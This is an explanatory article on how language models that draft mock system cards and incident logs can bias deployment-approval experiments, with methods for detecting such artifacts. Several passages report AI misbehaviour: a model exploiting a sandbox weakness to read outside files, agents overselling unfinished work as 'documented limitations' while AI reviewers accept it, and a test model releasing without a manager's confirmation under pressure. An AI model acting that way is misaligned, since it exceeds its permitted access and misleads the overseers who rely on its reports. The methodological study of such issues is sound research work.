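# Generator artifacts in mock system cards and incident logs written by language models

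## The approval experiment and the writing model's place in it

A deployment-approval experiment tests whether a language model will approve the release of a high-stakes AI system when part of the safety evidence is missing. Researchers show the model two documents about a fictional system and ask it to approve or refuse deployment. The system card describes the system and its safety tests, and the incident log lists what has gone wrong with it so far.

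The two documents together form the *dossier*, and the model under test is the *approving model*. A language model, the *writing model*, often drafts the dossier and can leave features in the text that the experimenters never specified. These *generator artifacts* can raise or lower approvals on their own, so the result may reflect the writing model's habits as well as the approving model's judgment.

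### How the experiment works

Researchers prepare each dossier in two versions. One contains all the safety evidence. The other has an *evidence gap*, a piece of evidence that the researchers left out or weakened on purpose. They submit each version many times, always in a fresh conversation, and record the share of runs that end in approval. The main result is the *gap effect*:

gap effect = approval rate with complete evidence − approval rate with the gap

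In an invented example, a regional ambulance service wants to adopt a dispatch assistant, a language model that reads the transcript of an emergency call as it comes in, proposes a priority level and picks an ambulance. A human dispatcher can overrule it. The four-page system card covers the intended use, accuracy on past calls, safety testing and human oversight. The incident log has twelve entries from a three-month pilot, including a misread address and a chest-pain call that the assistant ranked too low. In the complete version, the card includes a report from an independent red team, outsiders who attack a system to find out how it fails. The gap version omits only that report. The approving model has to decide whether the assistant may be deployed across the region.

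If a model approves the complete dossier in 80 of 100 runs and the dossier without the red-team report in 50 of 100, the gap effect is 30 percentage points. A model that ignored the missing report would have a gap effect near zero, but so would a model that refused everything. Researchers therefore need to publish both approval rates along with the difference.

Whether approval without the report is a mistake depends on how much the report should count. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) separates red-team findings from the release decision, which still requires someone to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whether mitigations exist and whether the compliance evidence is complete. An experimenter who scores every approval of the gap version as an error assumes that no dispatch assistant should go live without outside testing, which is a reasonable rule for ambulances.

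### Real system cards and incident logs

System cards grew out of model cards, which are standard summaries of a model's uses, limits and test results. A system card also covers the deployed system around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is about 210 pages long and reports tests in seven areas, from biological and chemical weapons risk to the model's own welfare. In the section on external red teaming, the security firm Gray Swan tried 1,804 attacks, drawn from public competitions, in 37 scenarios. An attacker's chance of success was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reports results on requests taken from adversarial human red-teaming.

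The Anthropic card also reports that an outside testing partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the severity as low, but it acknowledges that outside evaluators caught this and other recent incidents that its internal evaluations missed. A missing independent report is therefore a good choice for the gap in the ambulance dossier, because in-house testing may not replace the evidence it would have provided.

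Readers of a system card have to take much of it on trust. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) identified 56 safety claims in three domains in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An outsider could test only 29 of them by prompting the model. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour, or evaluations that nobody outside the company could repeat. The approving model in an experiment can't test any claims this way, because the dispatch assistant does not exist. It has only the text, so the way the text is written can influence it more.

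Real documentation is also uneven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, but only 75.2% had fields specifically about safety, and cards from the same developer tended to share a style. Even documents written to persuade expert reviewers can have gaps. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that one of its models could not scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that the case left unclear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools and guardrails, and gave few details of which teams would use it. A mock card with a missing piece is therefore realistic, but less so if the rest of the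 card is flawless.

The approve-or-refuse decision also has a counterpart in real paperwork. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a documentation template for high-stakes uses, has a field that records the release decision, the score thresholds, any dimension that fell below its minimum, and the rationale.

Mock incident logs are harder to model on real ones. The AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections, includes alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Much of the material in such collections comes from news coverage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. When developers hold fuller records, outsiders cannot analyse them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) tries to improve on this by requiring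 fields for the mechanism of each failure and marking a field as missing when the public record does not support an entry.

Early reports are also tentative. The European Commission first asks only for a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes for the final report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that even the number of people harmed may be hard to establish at the time of reporting. A believable twelve-entry log for the dispatch assistant would still have some provisional causes and some empty fields.

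### Why models write the mock documents

Real documents are hard to use in this experiment. A 210-page card is awkward to edit because deleting a report from one section leaves references to it in others, and a published card may have been in the approving model's training data. Researchers mostly can't get detailed incident records. The same shortage affects *assurance cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or meets some other requirement. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, report that public human-written cases are scarce because the data are sensitive. Two of the collections they used together contain 7 human-written cases and 217 written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

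The other reason to use a writing model is volume. Fifty fictional systems in two versions make a hundred dossiers of about sixteen paragraphs each, which few research groups will write by hand. Automated drafting of safety documents is also an established technique outside these experiments. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that takes a description of an intended use and produces a risk card with supporting evidence from the research literature.

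### Three routes to the verdict

The writing model can alter the content. When asked to draft the gap version of the ambulance card, it may add that "external specialists reviewed the system before the pilot", because cards usually contain a sentence like that. This partly closes the gap. An approving model that gives weight to the sentence is behaving sensibly, but the dossier no longer matches the experiment the researchers designed.

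The facts can also stay fixed while the style changes. One writing model may describe the chest-pain incident in calm, orderly prose with a bold "Resolved" at the end, and another may write the same facts as clipped notes. If every approving model approves the calm version more often, the cause is style. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how content gains prominence in AI-generated answers, lists stylistic bias among the known problems of using language models as judges.

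Finally, an approving model may favour text written by itself or by a relative from the same developer, beyond what the quality of the text explains. According to the same survey, the risk of circularity is greatest where one model writes the text, responds to it and scores it. Developers watch for related behaviour, and Anthropic's alignment assessment covers self-recognition bias. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that changing only the file names biased models' ratings, first of four human-written documents and then of 90 model-written ones. Saving a dossier under the name of the model that wrote it could therefore affect the approving model's verdict.

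### Shifts that cancel and shifts that do not

An artifact may raise approval of both versions equally, or it may affect one version more than the other. The figures below, which are invented, as is the example, show the difference for the ambulance dossier.

| Dossiers | Approved, complete evidence | Approved, no red-team report | Gap effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No artifacts | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
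| Reassuring style in both versions | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Stray mention of outside review in the gap version | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

If an artifact adds *c* points to approval of the complete version and *g* points to approval of the gap version, the measured gap effect is the true effect plus *c* − *g*, so equal shifts cancel. In the last row, *c* is 0 and *g* is 25, so a true effect of 30 points is measured as 5.

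The unequal shift is worse because it undermines the conclusion the experiment is meant to support. A researcher looking at the last row would report that the approving model barely responds to missing red-team evidence, when the writing model had supplied a substitute for it. Running the same dossiers more times would make the figure more precise without correcting it. The error can also go the other way. If the writing model inserts an apology for the absent report, refusals rise, and the approving model seems more sensitive to the gap than it would if the report were omitted without comment.

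Even equal shifts distort any claim about the level of approval, such as "the model approves half of all deployments that lack outside testing". Shifts also cannot stay equal near the limits of the scale. If the model already approves the complete version 98% of the time, a reassuring style can barely raise that rate, but it can still raise approval of the gap version, which shrinks the gap effect.

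### Model review of real assurance cases

Assurance cases offer the closest look at how language models handle missing safety evidence in genuine documents. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four human-written cases. The cases covered a car's lane management system, the trajectory prediction component of the Baidu Apollo self-driving system, a pump that lets patients dose their own painkillers, and the server software of a messaging service. Each model reviewed every case against four criteria from a published standard, with three styles of prompt and five runs of each, for a total of 960 reviews across the four models.

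The models graded the cases from 1 (no errors) to 5 (totally flawed), and their averages all fell between 2.5 and 3.75. DeepSeek-R1 was the harshest, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most lenient. Although their averages were similar, the models agreed little on individual ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Approval rates in a deployment experiment may well depend just as heavily on which model the researchers choose to give approval.

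The models had mixed results at finding missing evidence. The pump's safety case claimed without support that the design prevented overinfusion. DeepSeek-R1 found this and asked for test results or a hazard analysis. Gemini 2.0 Flash also found it, but wrongly flagged a supported claim with the same label. Every model missed some unsupported claims. The models also tended to object when a case cited documents they hadn't been given, so a mock card that refers to an annex outside the dossier may create a second, accidental gap. Detailed instructions improved the reviews considerably, but Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

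These results do not measure a gap effect, because the unsupported claims were already in the cases and there was no matched complete version to compare. One co-author scored the quality of all 960 reviews, and current models are far more capable than the four in the study. Because people wrote all the cases, the study also does not show what a writing model would have changed.

Ikhwantri and Marijan trained classifiers to tell human-written assurance cases from ones written by GPT-4o. The best reached an accuracy of 0.97, with two errors in 72 test cases. This somewhat overstates how well the method works, because GPT-4o had written 61 of the 72, so always answering "model" would have scored 0.85. GPT-4o had also inferred the links between the claims in its own cases, and the classifiers may have detected traces of that step. Small language models that saw only the text and four labelled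 examples had accuracies of 0.21 to 0.63. The study is fair evidence that a writing model leaves a detectable mark on safety arguments, but it did not test whether the mark changes anyone's decision.

Searches of arXiv up to early December 2026 found no study that measures generator artifacts in deployment-approval dossiers. One automatically generated scenario in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) resembles the approval experiment. In it, an attacker insists that the release window is closing, and the model under test finalises a production release without the release manager's confirmation. However, the scenario tests resistance to pressure and does not vary the model that wrote it. For now, evidence on generator artifacts must come from similar tasks, chiefly those where language models judge or review other documents.

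## How free drafting changes more than the evidence gap

The quickest way to make the gap version of a dossier is to ask a writing model for a system card "without red-team evidence". In this kind of free drafting, the model rewrites the whole card and can change anything in it. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines experiments that edit one detail of a prompt and measure the change in a model's answer. It treats every such edit as a compound treatment, because changing the detail always changes the wording too. Free drafting adds many more changes to that treatment.

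### One passage in two drafts

In this invented example, the complete version of the ambulance card contains the following paragraph:

> An outside security firm attacked the assistant for nine days and changed a call's priority level in 7 of 240 attempts. The developer has fixed five of the seven weaknesses. On past calls the assistant chose the same priority level as a senior dispatcher 91% of the time, and 84% of the time when the line was noisy. A dispatcher can overrule the assistant.

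The experimenters want the gap version to lose the first two sentences and keep the rest word for word. If a writing model drafts the paragraph afresh, they may get this instead, with a letter after each unintended difference:

> The assistant has not yet undergone independent red-team testing (a). The development team carried out a thorough internal safety review before the pilot (b). On past calls the assistant generally chose the same priority level as a senior dispatcher (c), with strong results across call types (d). A dispatcher confirms every proposal before an ambulance leaves (e). The service will continue to monitor performance closely and is committed to patient safety (f).

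| Mark | Unintended difference | Probable effect on approvals |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Announces an absence that the experimenters meant to leave unmentioned | Lowers them |
| (b) | Invents a review that partly replaces the missing report | Raises them |
| (c) | Swaps the 91% figure for "generally" | Lowers them |
| (d) | Swaps the weaker result on noisy lines for praise | Raises them |
| (e) | Turns the power to overrule into a check on every call | Raises them |
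| (f) | Adds a promise and a warmer tone | Raises them slightly |

The draft is also twice as long as the planned text, at 66 words against 33. If approvals fall by 10 points, the missing report, the announcement and the vaguer accuracy claim may all have contributed, and the reassurances may have made the fall smaller. The approval rates alone can't separate these effects.

### Documented changes in system cards

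Several of these differences have close counterparts in published studies, although none involved asking a model for a dossier with a deliberate gap. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rearrange 48 existing model cards to fit a standard template. The prompt told the model to add nothing and to write "Not available" where the original had no information. The model still added or misinterpreted content in 147 of 1,440 subsections (10.2%). The rate was highest, at 31.2%, in the subsections on intended users and ethical considerations. The model added broad claims about safety practices to one card, which is very close to difference (b).

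The rearranged cards also lost information. The median card kept 93.8% of its individual pieces of information, and the worst kept 47.9%. The cards often lost practical advice and explanations of why developers ran a test, so a missing caveat like the one in (d) is realistic. Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but a free-drafting model lacks the source text that the model in this study had.

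Extra length has some support too. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) reports that its model-written cards were longer than human ones.

A model asked to write a contrasting example can also change more than the intended feature. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) asked a model for statements that someone who shares the philosopher Derek Parfit's beliefs would reject. Many of the results were statements that almost anyone would reject, such as "I support slavery". By analogy, a model asked for a card without red-team evidence may describe a generally careless developer, and a model deciding whether to approve the deployment would refuse it for reasons other than the missing evidence.

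An instruction not to mention red teaming does not reliably prevent the announcement in (a). *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. Rana first measured *P*, the probability that the model would give the word without the ban. The chance of a violation rose with *P* roughly as σ(−2.95 + 2.76*P*), where σ is the logistic function. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when *P* was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. In 27% of the failures, the ban itself had made the word more likely. Testing one small model on one-word answers is very different from having a model write a four-page card, but readers of system cards expect a mention of red teaming, so the pressure to include one is probably high.

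Whether a card mentions that a report is missing changes what the experiment measures. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are poor at detecting text removed from a document, and that they do substantially better when a placeholder marks the spot. When the card mentions the gap, the experiment tests how the approving model weighs it. If the report is simply left out, the experiment also tests whether the model detects the gap. Both are reasonable to study, but free drafting may mix them within one set of dossiers.

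The softened accuracy claim in (c) is only plausible, because these studies did not measure how often a model weakens one claim when asked to leave out another.

### Incident logs

For logs, the best evidence comes from digital forensics. In *Addressing the dataset gap problem with Generative AI*, Plankl, Göbel and Baier (2026) used language models to invent computer activity for training and testing investigators. In GPT-4o-mini's scenarios, people sometimes used files before anyone had created them, and the activity often passed from one user to another without the required account switch. Rewording the prompt did not remove all of these errors, though the newer GPT-5-mini did follow the rules. Models also invented email settings. When the prompt gave no dates, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash placed events in 2023, and GPT-5-mini placed them in 2025.

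In the ambulance dossier, similar errors could date a software fix before the incident that prompted it, or the log three years before the pilot. A model that would otherwise approve might then refuse because the documents contradict each other. The models that write the documents also default to different years, which creates a difference between them unrelated to their prose.

Three other problems are plausible but lack direct evidence: incidents at even intervals, a root cause for every incident, and too many incidents marked as resolved. The fact sheet might record that on 14 April the assistant ranked a chest-pain call too low, that a dispatcher corrected the ranking, and that the cause of the error is still unknown. A writing model could easily add "Root cause: insufficient weighting of symptom descriptions. Status: resolved." Twelve entries like that would suggest that the team understands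 and controls its system, which is a kind of safety evidence.

Researchers can check for these problems with simple arithmetic. If twelve incidents fell at random over 90 days, the chance that every pair would be at least three days apart is (1 − 11 × 3/90)<sup>12</sup>, or about 0.4%. Real incidents may cluster even more, for instance after a software update, so a log with no two entries close together looks arranged. Researchers can also count the unknown causes and open incidents in each log and compare the complete and gap versions.

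### Human-written and model-written test questions

The closest historical comparison is a dataset of short questions about risks from advanced AI, which Anthropic released in 2022. It covers 16 behaviours, such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. Perez and colleagues gave crowdworkers and a language model similar instructions for writing two-choice questions. Crowdworkers then checked samples of both sets and scored them nearly the same. They judged the labels correct for 97% of the human-written questions and 93% of the model-written ones, and rated their relevance at 4.39 and 4.13 out of 5.

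The human-written and model-written questions produced quite different results, however. In 2024, researchers gave both sets to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku and recorded how often each model chose the answer that matched the tested behaviour. The rates for the two sets differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

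That last figure may be unreliable, because the same researchers found inverted answer keys in the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories. An inverted key in one set would turn 25% into 75%, which would account for most of the difference. The averages across 16 behaviours are better evidence.

A linear classifier using numerical representations of the questions distinguished human-written from model-written ones with 99% accuracy. Some of the differences were trivial. For example, all of the human-written questions and none of the model-written ones ended with "Answer:". A few model-written answer choices contained hints such as "(CORRECT)".

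The researchers then generated new questions with a more recent model and steered it towards the topics in the human-written set. The average response gap shrank to 2–3 points and the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%. The gap shrank this far only with topic matching, which suggests that much of the original difference came from the questions' topics. For dossiers, this means the content should be fixed before the prose. The classifier's 70% accuracy also shows that two sets of questions can get similar answers even when their text is distinguishable.

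A quality score from a model would not have exposed the problem. GPT-4o mini gave the original model-written questions an average of 8.1 out of 10 and the human-written ones 7.2, although crowdworkers slightly preferred the human-written ones. The grader was not necessarily wrong, because the human-written set contained flaws. But its scores measured how well each question fitted a rubric, and two sets of questions can both do that while drawing different answers.

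Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, found a similar split between validity and difficulty. They had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities). After repeated prompt revisions and automatic filtering, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions met the original guidelines. Sixteen language-processing researchers compared model-written and human-written items without knowing which was which, and often preferred the model-written ones.

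Gill and colleagues then kept only the valid items and tested five models. Most scored higher on the model-written tests. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, scored 74.3 on the human-written DROP questions and 90.9 on the model-written ones, measured by overlap with the correct answer. The models' ranking also changed. On the strictest CondaQA measure, which requires a correct answer for every edited version of a passage, Llama-3.3-70B ranked first of the five on human-written items and last on model-written ones.

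A freely drafted dossier could therefore pass a careful review and still not test what it was meant to test. If the writing model makes the gap too obvious, approving models will look more careful than they would with a real, messy card. The ranking on Llama-3.3-70B also suggests that such dossiers may be unreliable even for comparing approving models with each other.

### Overstatement and the reviewers who miss it

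Having another model review each dossier may not solve the problem, because the reviewer may accept false claims. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, describes AI agents that oversell unfinished work and play down its problems. Their output often lists many completed steps, sometimes with check marks, and presents a skipped part of the task as a "documented limitation" or future work. AI reviewers often accept these accounts. They are less likely to miss cheating when their instructions tell them to look for it and what kind to expect.

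The essay draws mainly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often on very hard tasks, and contains no controlled comparison. Its author also gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would decline greatly within a year. A model drafting a mock card is describing a fictional developer's work, so it has less obvious reason to oversell. Even so, the style Redwood Research describes would be a serious artifact in a gap version, because it presents missing work as a minor, well-managed limitation.

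Reviewers also often miss omissions, a second weakness that matters even when the text is honest. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single planted error. They measured how often a language model gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half, so that chance would be 0.5. Across eight judge setups, the results were 0.79–0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50–0.63 for omissions. The judges did not use extended reasoning, which might have improved their results. Still, a reviewer asked only "Is anything wrong with this dossier?" is likely to miss what the writing model left out.

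### Reconciling every claim with the fact sheet

Claim reconciliation replaces that general question with many small ones. Before anyone writes prose, the experimenters must finalize a *fact sheet* that lists every fact the dossier must contain. The procedure has six steps.

1. Mark each entry on the fact sheet as belonging to both versions or only to the complete one. In the example above, the results of the outside attacks belong only to the complete version. The accuracy figures and the dispatcher's power to overrule belong to both.

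2. Split each finished dossier into single claims. "The assistant matched the dispatcher 91% of the time, and 84% when the line was noisy" becomes two claims. Toma and colleagues had GPT-4o mini do this for their 48 cards, and two of them corrected the lists in three rounds. The median card yielded 69 claims, and the lists needed few corrections.

3. Look up every claim on the fact sheet. A claim with no matching entry is an addition, such as the internal review in (b). Check its strength as well as its subject, because "can overrule" and "confirms every proposal" are different facts.

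4. Go through the fact sheet in the other direction and ask of each entry whether the dossier contains it fully, partly or not at all. This finds losses such as the 84% figure.

5. Search the whole gap version, including the log, for traces of the removed evidence. A log entry about "the weakness that outside testers reported" would reveal that a red-team exercise took place.

6. Compare the claim lists of the two versions. Apart from the planned gap, they should be identical. Correct any difference and repeat the check on the corrected text, since a repair can introduce new errors.

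The search for traces needs particular care. In the notes that Fox and colleagues used, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of 126 attempts failed verification, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Cross-references in system cards cause the same problem.

A model can do much of this work, but people should check the facts on which the experiment depends. In Fox and colleagues' study, checking facts one by one improved the detection of omissions, but the more sensitive of their two methods still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct notes. Their methods first had to extract the facts from a transcript, whereas the experimenters here already have the list. The choice of checker also matters, because two instances of the same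 model may share blind spots. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), for example, used Llama 3 70B to rewrite company transcripts and a second instance of the same model to flag invented figures.

### The masked-passage classifier

Claim reconciliation can miss differences that are not claims, such as tone, length and word choice. To detect those, the experimenters hide the passage they manipulated and train a *masked-passage classifier* to predict from the remaining text whether a dossier is complete or has the gap. If the gap is the only difference, the remaining text contains no clue.

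The idea comes from research on natural language inference, in which a model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple classifier could often predict the answer from the second sentence alone, because crowdworkers had left patterns in the sentences they wrote. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) repeated the test on model-written sentences. Classifiers trained on human-written sentences reached accuracies of 0.82 and 0.88 on GPT-4's sentences, compared with 0.64 and 0.72 on human-written ones. The word "there" was one giveaway, and the models may have copied it from examples in their prompts. Experimenters who include a sample dossier in the prompt should therefore use the same sample for both versions.

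For deployment dossiers, the test works as follows.

1. In the complete version, replace the red-team passage with a fixed marker. In the gap version, put the same marker in place of whatever text stands there, including any announcement of the gap. Mask planned differences elsewhere too, such as an entry in the table of contents.

2. Group the dossiers by brief, the specification of one fictional system and its deployment. Keep both versions of the ambulance dossier together, either in the training data or in the test data, so that vocabulary peculiar to ambulances does not distort the result.

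3. Train a simple classifier on counts of words and word pairs, along with the length of the text. A simple one is easier to inspect afterwards.

4. Have it pick the gap version from each pair in the test data. Rotate the groups until every brief has served as a test.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a result reliably above that means the text outside the planned gap differs systematically between the conditions. With 50 briefs, guessing would identify 32 or more pairs correctly only about 3% of the time, so 64% accuracy is good evidence of a leak, while 56% could easily be luck. This threshold is approximate because the rotated training sets overlap. To get a more exact one, researchers can repeatedly swap the labels at random within pairs, retrain the classifier, and count how often its accuracy is at least as high as the real result.

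A classifier could reach 100% accuracy from a harmless heading that appears only in gap versions, so high accuracy does not show that the leak changed any approvals. The next step is to list the words the classifier relied on most and read the dossiers it identified with the most confidence. If the cause is a stray claim, the experimenters correct it. If the cause is general wording, they can copy all the text outside the masked passage from one version to the other and rerun the test. Human-written templates, or a model that rewrites both versions, prevent many of these differences.

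When some difference between the versions has to stay, researchers can show the masked dossiers to the approving model. Masking removes the manipulated passage from both versions, so a difference in approval rates points to the surrounding text. If the model approves 62% of the masked complete versions and 55% of the masked gap versions, the surrounding text may account for about 7 points of the measured gap effect. This estimate is rough because the marker may also make the model more cautious.

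The dossiers may contain artifacts even if the classifier's accuracy is near 50%. The classifier may be too simple, or there may be too few dossiers to learn from. Some artifacts also can't be detected from one part of a text alone. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with a dataset that has the correct answer written in the first sentence of each pair. A classifier that sees only the second sentence performs at chance, while one that sees both gets every answer right. In the ambulance dossier, the invented internal review replaces the red-team passage. The mask hides it from the classifier, so only claim reconciliation will detect it.

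## Building dossiers from fixed facts and human templates

Free drafting goes wrong because the writing model controls the whole text of both versions. In a *hybrid dossier*, people write the template and a model writes only the passages they have marked for it. The experimenters settle the facts before writing begins, and both versions use the same shared text.

### The fact sheet

RIKER, a method for testing how well language models find information in business documents, starts from the facts. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) fills a database with every person, date, amount and relationship before generating any document. Templates then turn the records into leases, field reports by sales agents and staff evaluations. Roig uses no language model in this process, because models that write test data can introduce their own biases.

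For each lease, the database lists which clauses are present and which are missing, so a question about a missing pet deposit has a known answer. A fact sheet needs the same kind of entry, stating that the gap version has no red-team results and that nothing in the dossier mentions their absence.

RIKER also draws names from shared pools, so the agent who closes a lease is the same person in the field report and the staff evaluation. The system card and incident log need similar links. If the ambulance pilot runs from March to May in the card, every log entry must fall within those months.

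Here is part of the fact sheet for the ambulance dossier, an invented example:

| No. | Fact | Document | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outside firm attacked the assistant for nine days and changed the priority level in 7 of 240 attempts | Card | Complete only |
| 2 | The developer has fixed five of the seven weaknesses | Card | Complete only |
| 3 | The assistant agreed with a senior dispatcher on 91% of past calls, and on 84% when the line was noisy | Card | Both |
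| 4 | The past calls came from the service's own archive | Card | Both |
| 5 | A dispatcher can overrule the assistant | Card | Both |
| 6 | On 14 April the assistant ranked a chest-pain call too low | Log | Both |
| 7 | A dispatcher corrected the ranking | Log | Both |
| 8 | The cause is unknown and the entry is still open | Log | Both |

Generating documents from a database also makes it easy to replace all incidental details. Roig produced four document collections from the same settings but with different names, dates and wording. Across the collections, accuracy varied by 1.5 percentage points for the two strongest models and by 6.1 points for the weakest of the four, but the models' ranking stayed the same. Experimenters can do the same with a set of dossiers. If new names and dates change the gap effect much more than repeated runs do, the result depends on details that should not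 matter.

RIKER has an easier task, however, because it tests whether a model can extract a fact, and the database contains the right answer. Whether an ambulance service should deploy the assistant can't be checked against a database. Roig also claims that a system that fails on these documents will fail on real ones, but that success on them does not guarantee success elsewhere.

### The skeleton and its marked passages

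For the skeleton, experimenters take the headings, their order and the purpose of each paragraph from published system cards, and the log's fields from public incident records. They should write their own sentences, because a model acting as approver may recognise real ones. Unpublished deployment paperwork, if they can get it, can also provide realistic detail.

They then mark every passage in one of three ways:

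- *Fixed* passages are human-written and contain whatever the decision is likely to depend on, such as test results, limits on use and the evidence that the gap will remove.
- *List-filled* passages are human-written sentences or fields with slots for items such as dates and call types.
- *Model-written* passages supply background that should sound natural and differ between briefs.

With curly brackets around the slots, the card paragraph looks like this:

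> {gap passage: facts 1 and 2} On past calls the assistant chose the same priority level as a senior dispatcher {91}% of the time, and {84}% of the time when the line was noisy. {model-written sentence: fact 4} A dispatcher can overrule the assistant.

The log entry has more slots:

> {date}. {call type}. {error}. Cause: {cause}. Status: {status}. {one or two model-written sentences: facts 6 and 7}

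Lists need rules about which items can go together. For *SHELF*, a benchmark of library cataloguing tasks, Bommarito (2026) chose the subject, genre and register of each document independently to test whether a model can tell those properties apart. This produced assignments such as professional sermons about networks and biotechnology. In an incident log, independent choices could give an entry an unknown cause and the status "resolved, cause removed", and an approving model might reasonably distrust such a log.

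The prompt for a model-written passage can be short. *Beyond Tables* (2026), a benchmark for turning documents into databases, has a model write one section at a time. The prompt contains the end of the previous section, a length, a style and a list of facts the model must include. For a dossier, experimenters should also tell the model not to add other facts.

They should also not mention red teaming in the prompt, even to forbid it. Rana's experiment showed that banning a word can make a model more likely to use it. A model asked to write one sentence about archived calls is unlikely to mention outside testers anyway.

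### Shared text and the swapped passage

The writing model fills each marked passage once per brief, and a script copies the result into both versions, so they differ only in the gap passage.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) used this kind of swap in SAFE, a test of whether models inspect optional safety evidence before launching a system. In one experiment with 50 scenarios, Tafveez changed only the text about the cost of getting the evidence and the duties that would follow from it. When inspection was free and created no duties, all four models inspected every time. When it cost 60 points, against a reward of 100 for a successful launch, the inspection rate fell to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for OpenAI's o3. Since the scenario text stayed the same, differences in how the system was described can't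 explain the drop.

An artifact in the shared text of a hybrid dossier appears in both versions, so most of its effect cancels out in a comparison between them. Some of the effect could remain, because a reassuring sentence could count for more when the red-team results are missing.

Removing the gap passage also makes the dossier shorter, and models can react to almost any edit. In *Compared to What?*, changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions altered a model's answer 14.9% of the time, and rewording one sentence altered it 14.1% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers reanalysed an earlier study of medical prompts against a baseline of this kind, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect.

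A third version of the dossier can provide such a baseline. It keeps the red-team results but loses a neutral passage of the same length, such as two sentences about the layout of the dispatcher's screen. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses the same logic to measure how much a model depends on finding the correct answer in its source text:

effect of the missing content = effect of removing it − effect of a placebo edit

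Suppose the approving model accepts the complete dossier in 80% of runs, the dossier without the screen layout in 77%, and the dossier without the red-team results in 50%. Removing the red-team results lowers acceptance by 30 points, but about 3 of those points come from deleting text of any sort.

Correcting for the effect of neutral edits can change a conclusion. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) examined programs that predict whether a conference will accept a paper. In 93 papers, removing evidence lowered the two target scores by only about 0.03 standard deviations more than removing neutral text did, and the confidence intervals included zero. Without the neutral deletions, any score change after an edit could have been mistaken for sensitivity to evidence.

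### Several writing models for each brief

If one model fills every marked passage, its habits appear throughout the set, and asking it for variety may not help much. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write source texts with different topics, lengths and styles for translation tests. Each model's texts on different topics still resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. The texts measured were in Bemba and Aymara, which these models write less well, and Xu and colleagues expect much weaker patterns in languages such as English.

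It is therefore better to have several models fill the same brief. Bommarito gave 15 models identical specifications, each with a code computed from its content, so any difference between two models' documents had to come from the writing. With three writing models, 50 briefs produce 150 sets of shared text, and making two versions of each gives 300 dossiers. Using more models will not remove every bias, since *Silencer* (2025) found several causes for models' bias in their own favour on benchmarks they generate.

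The hybrid design makes it harder to study the writing models themselves. Each model contributes only a few sentences, so the dossiers may be too similar to show how much the choice of model can matter. Studying that requires an additional set of dossiers written entirely by models.

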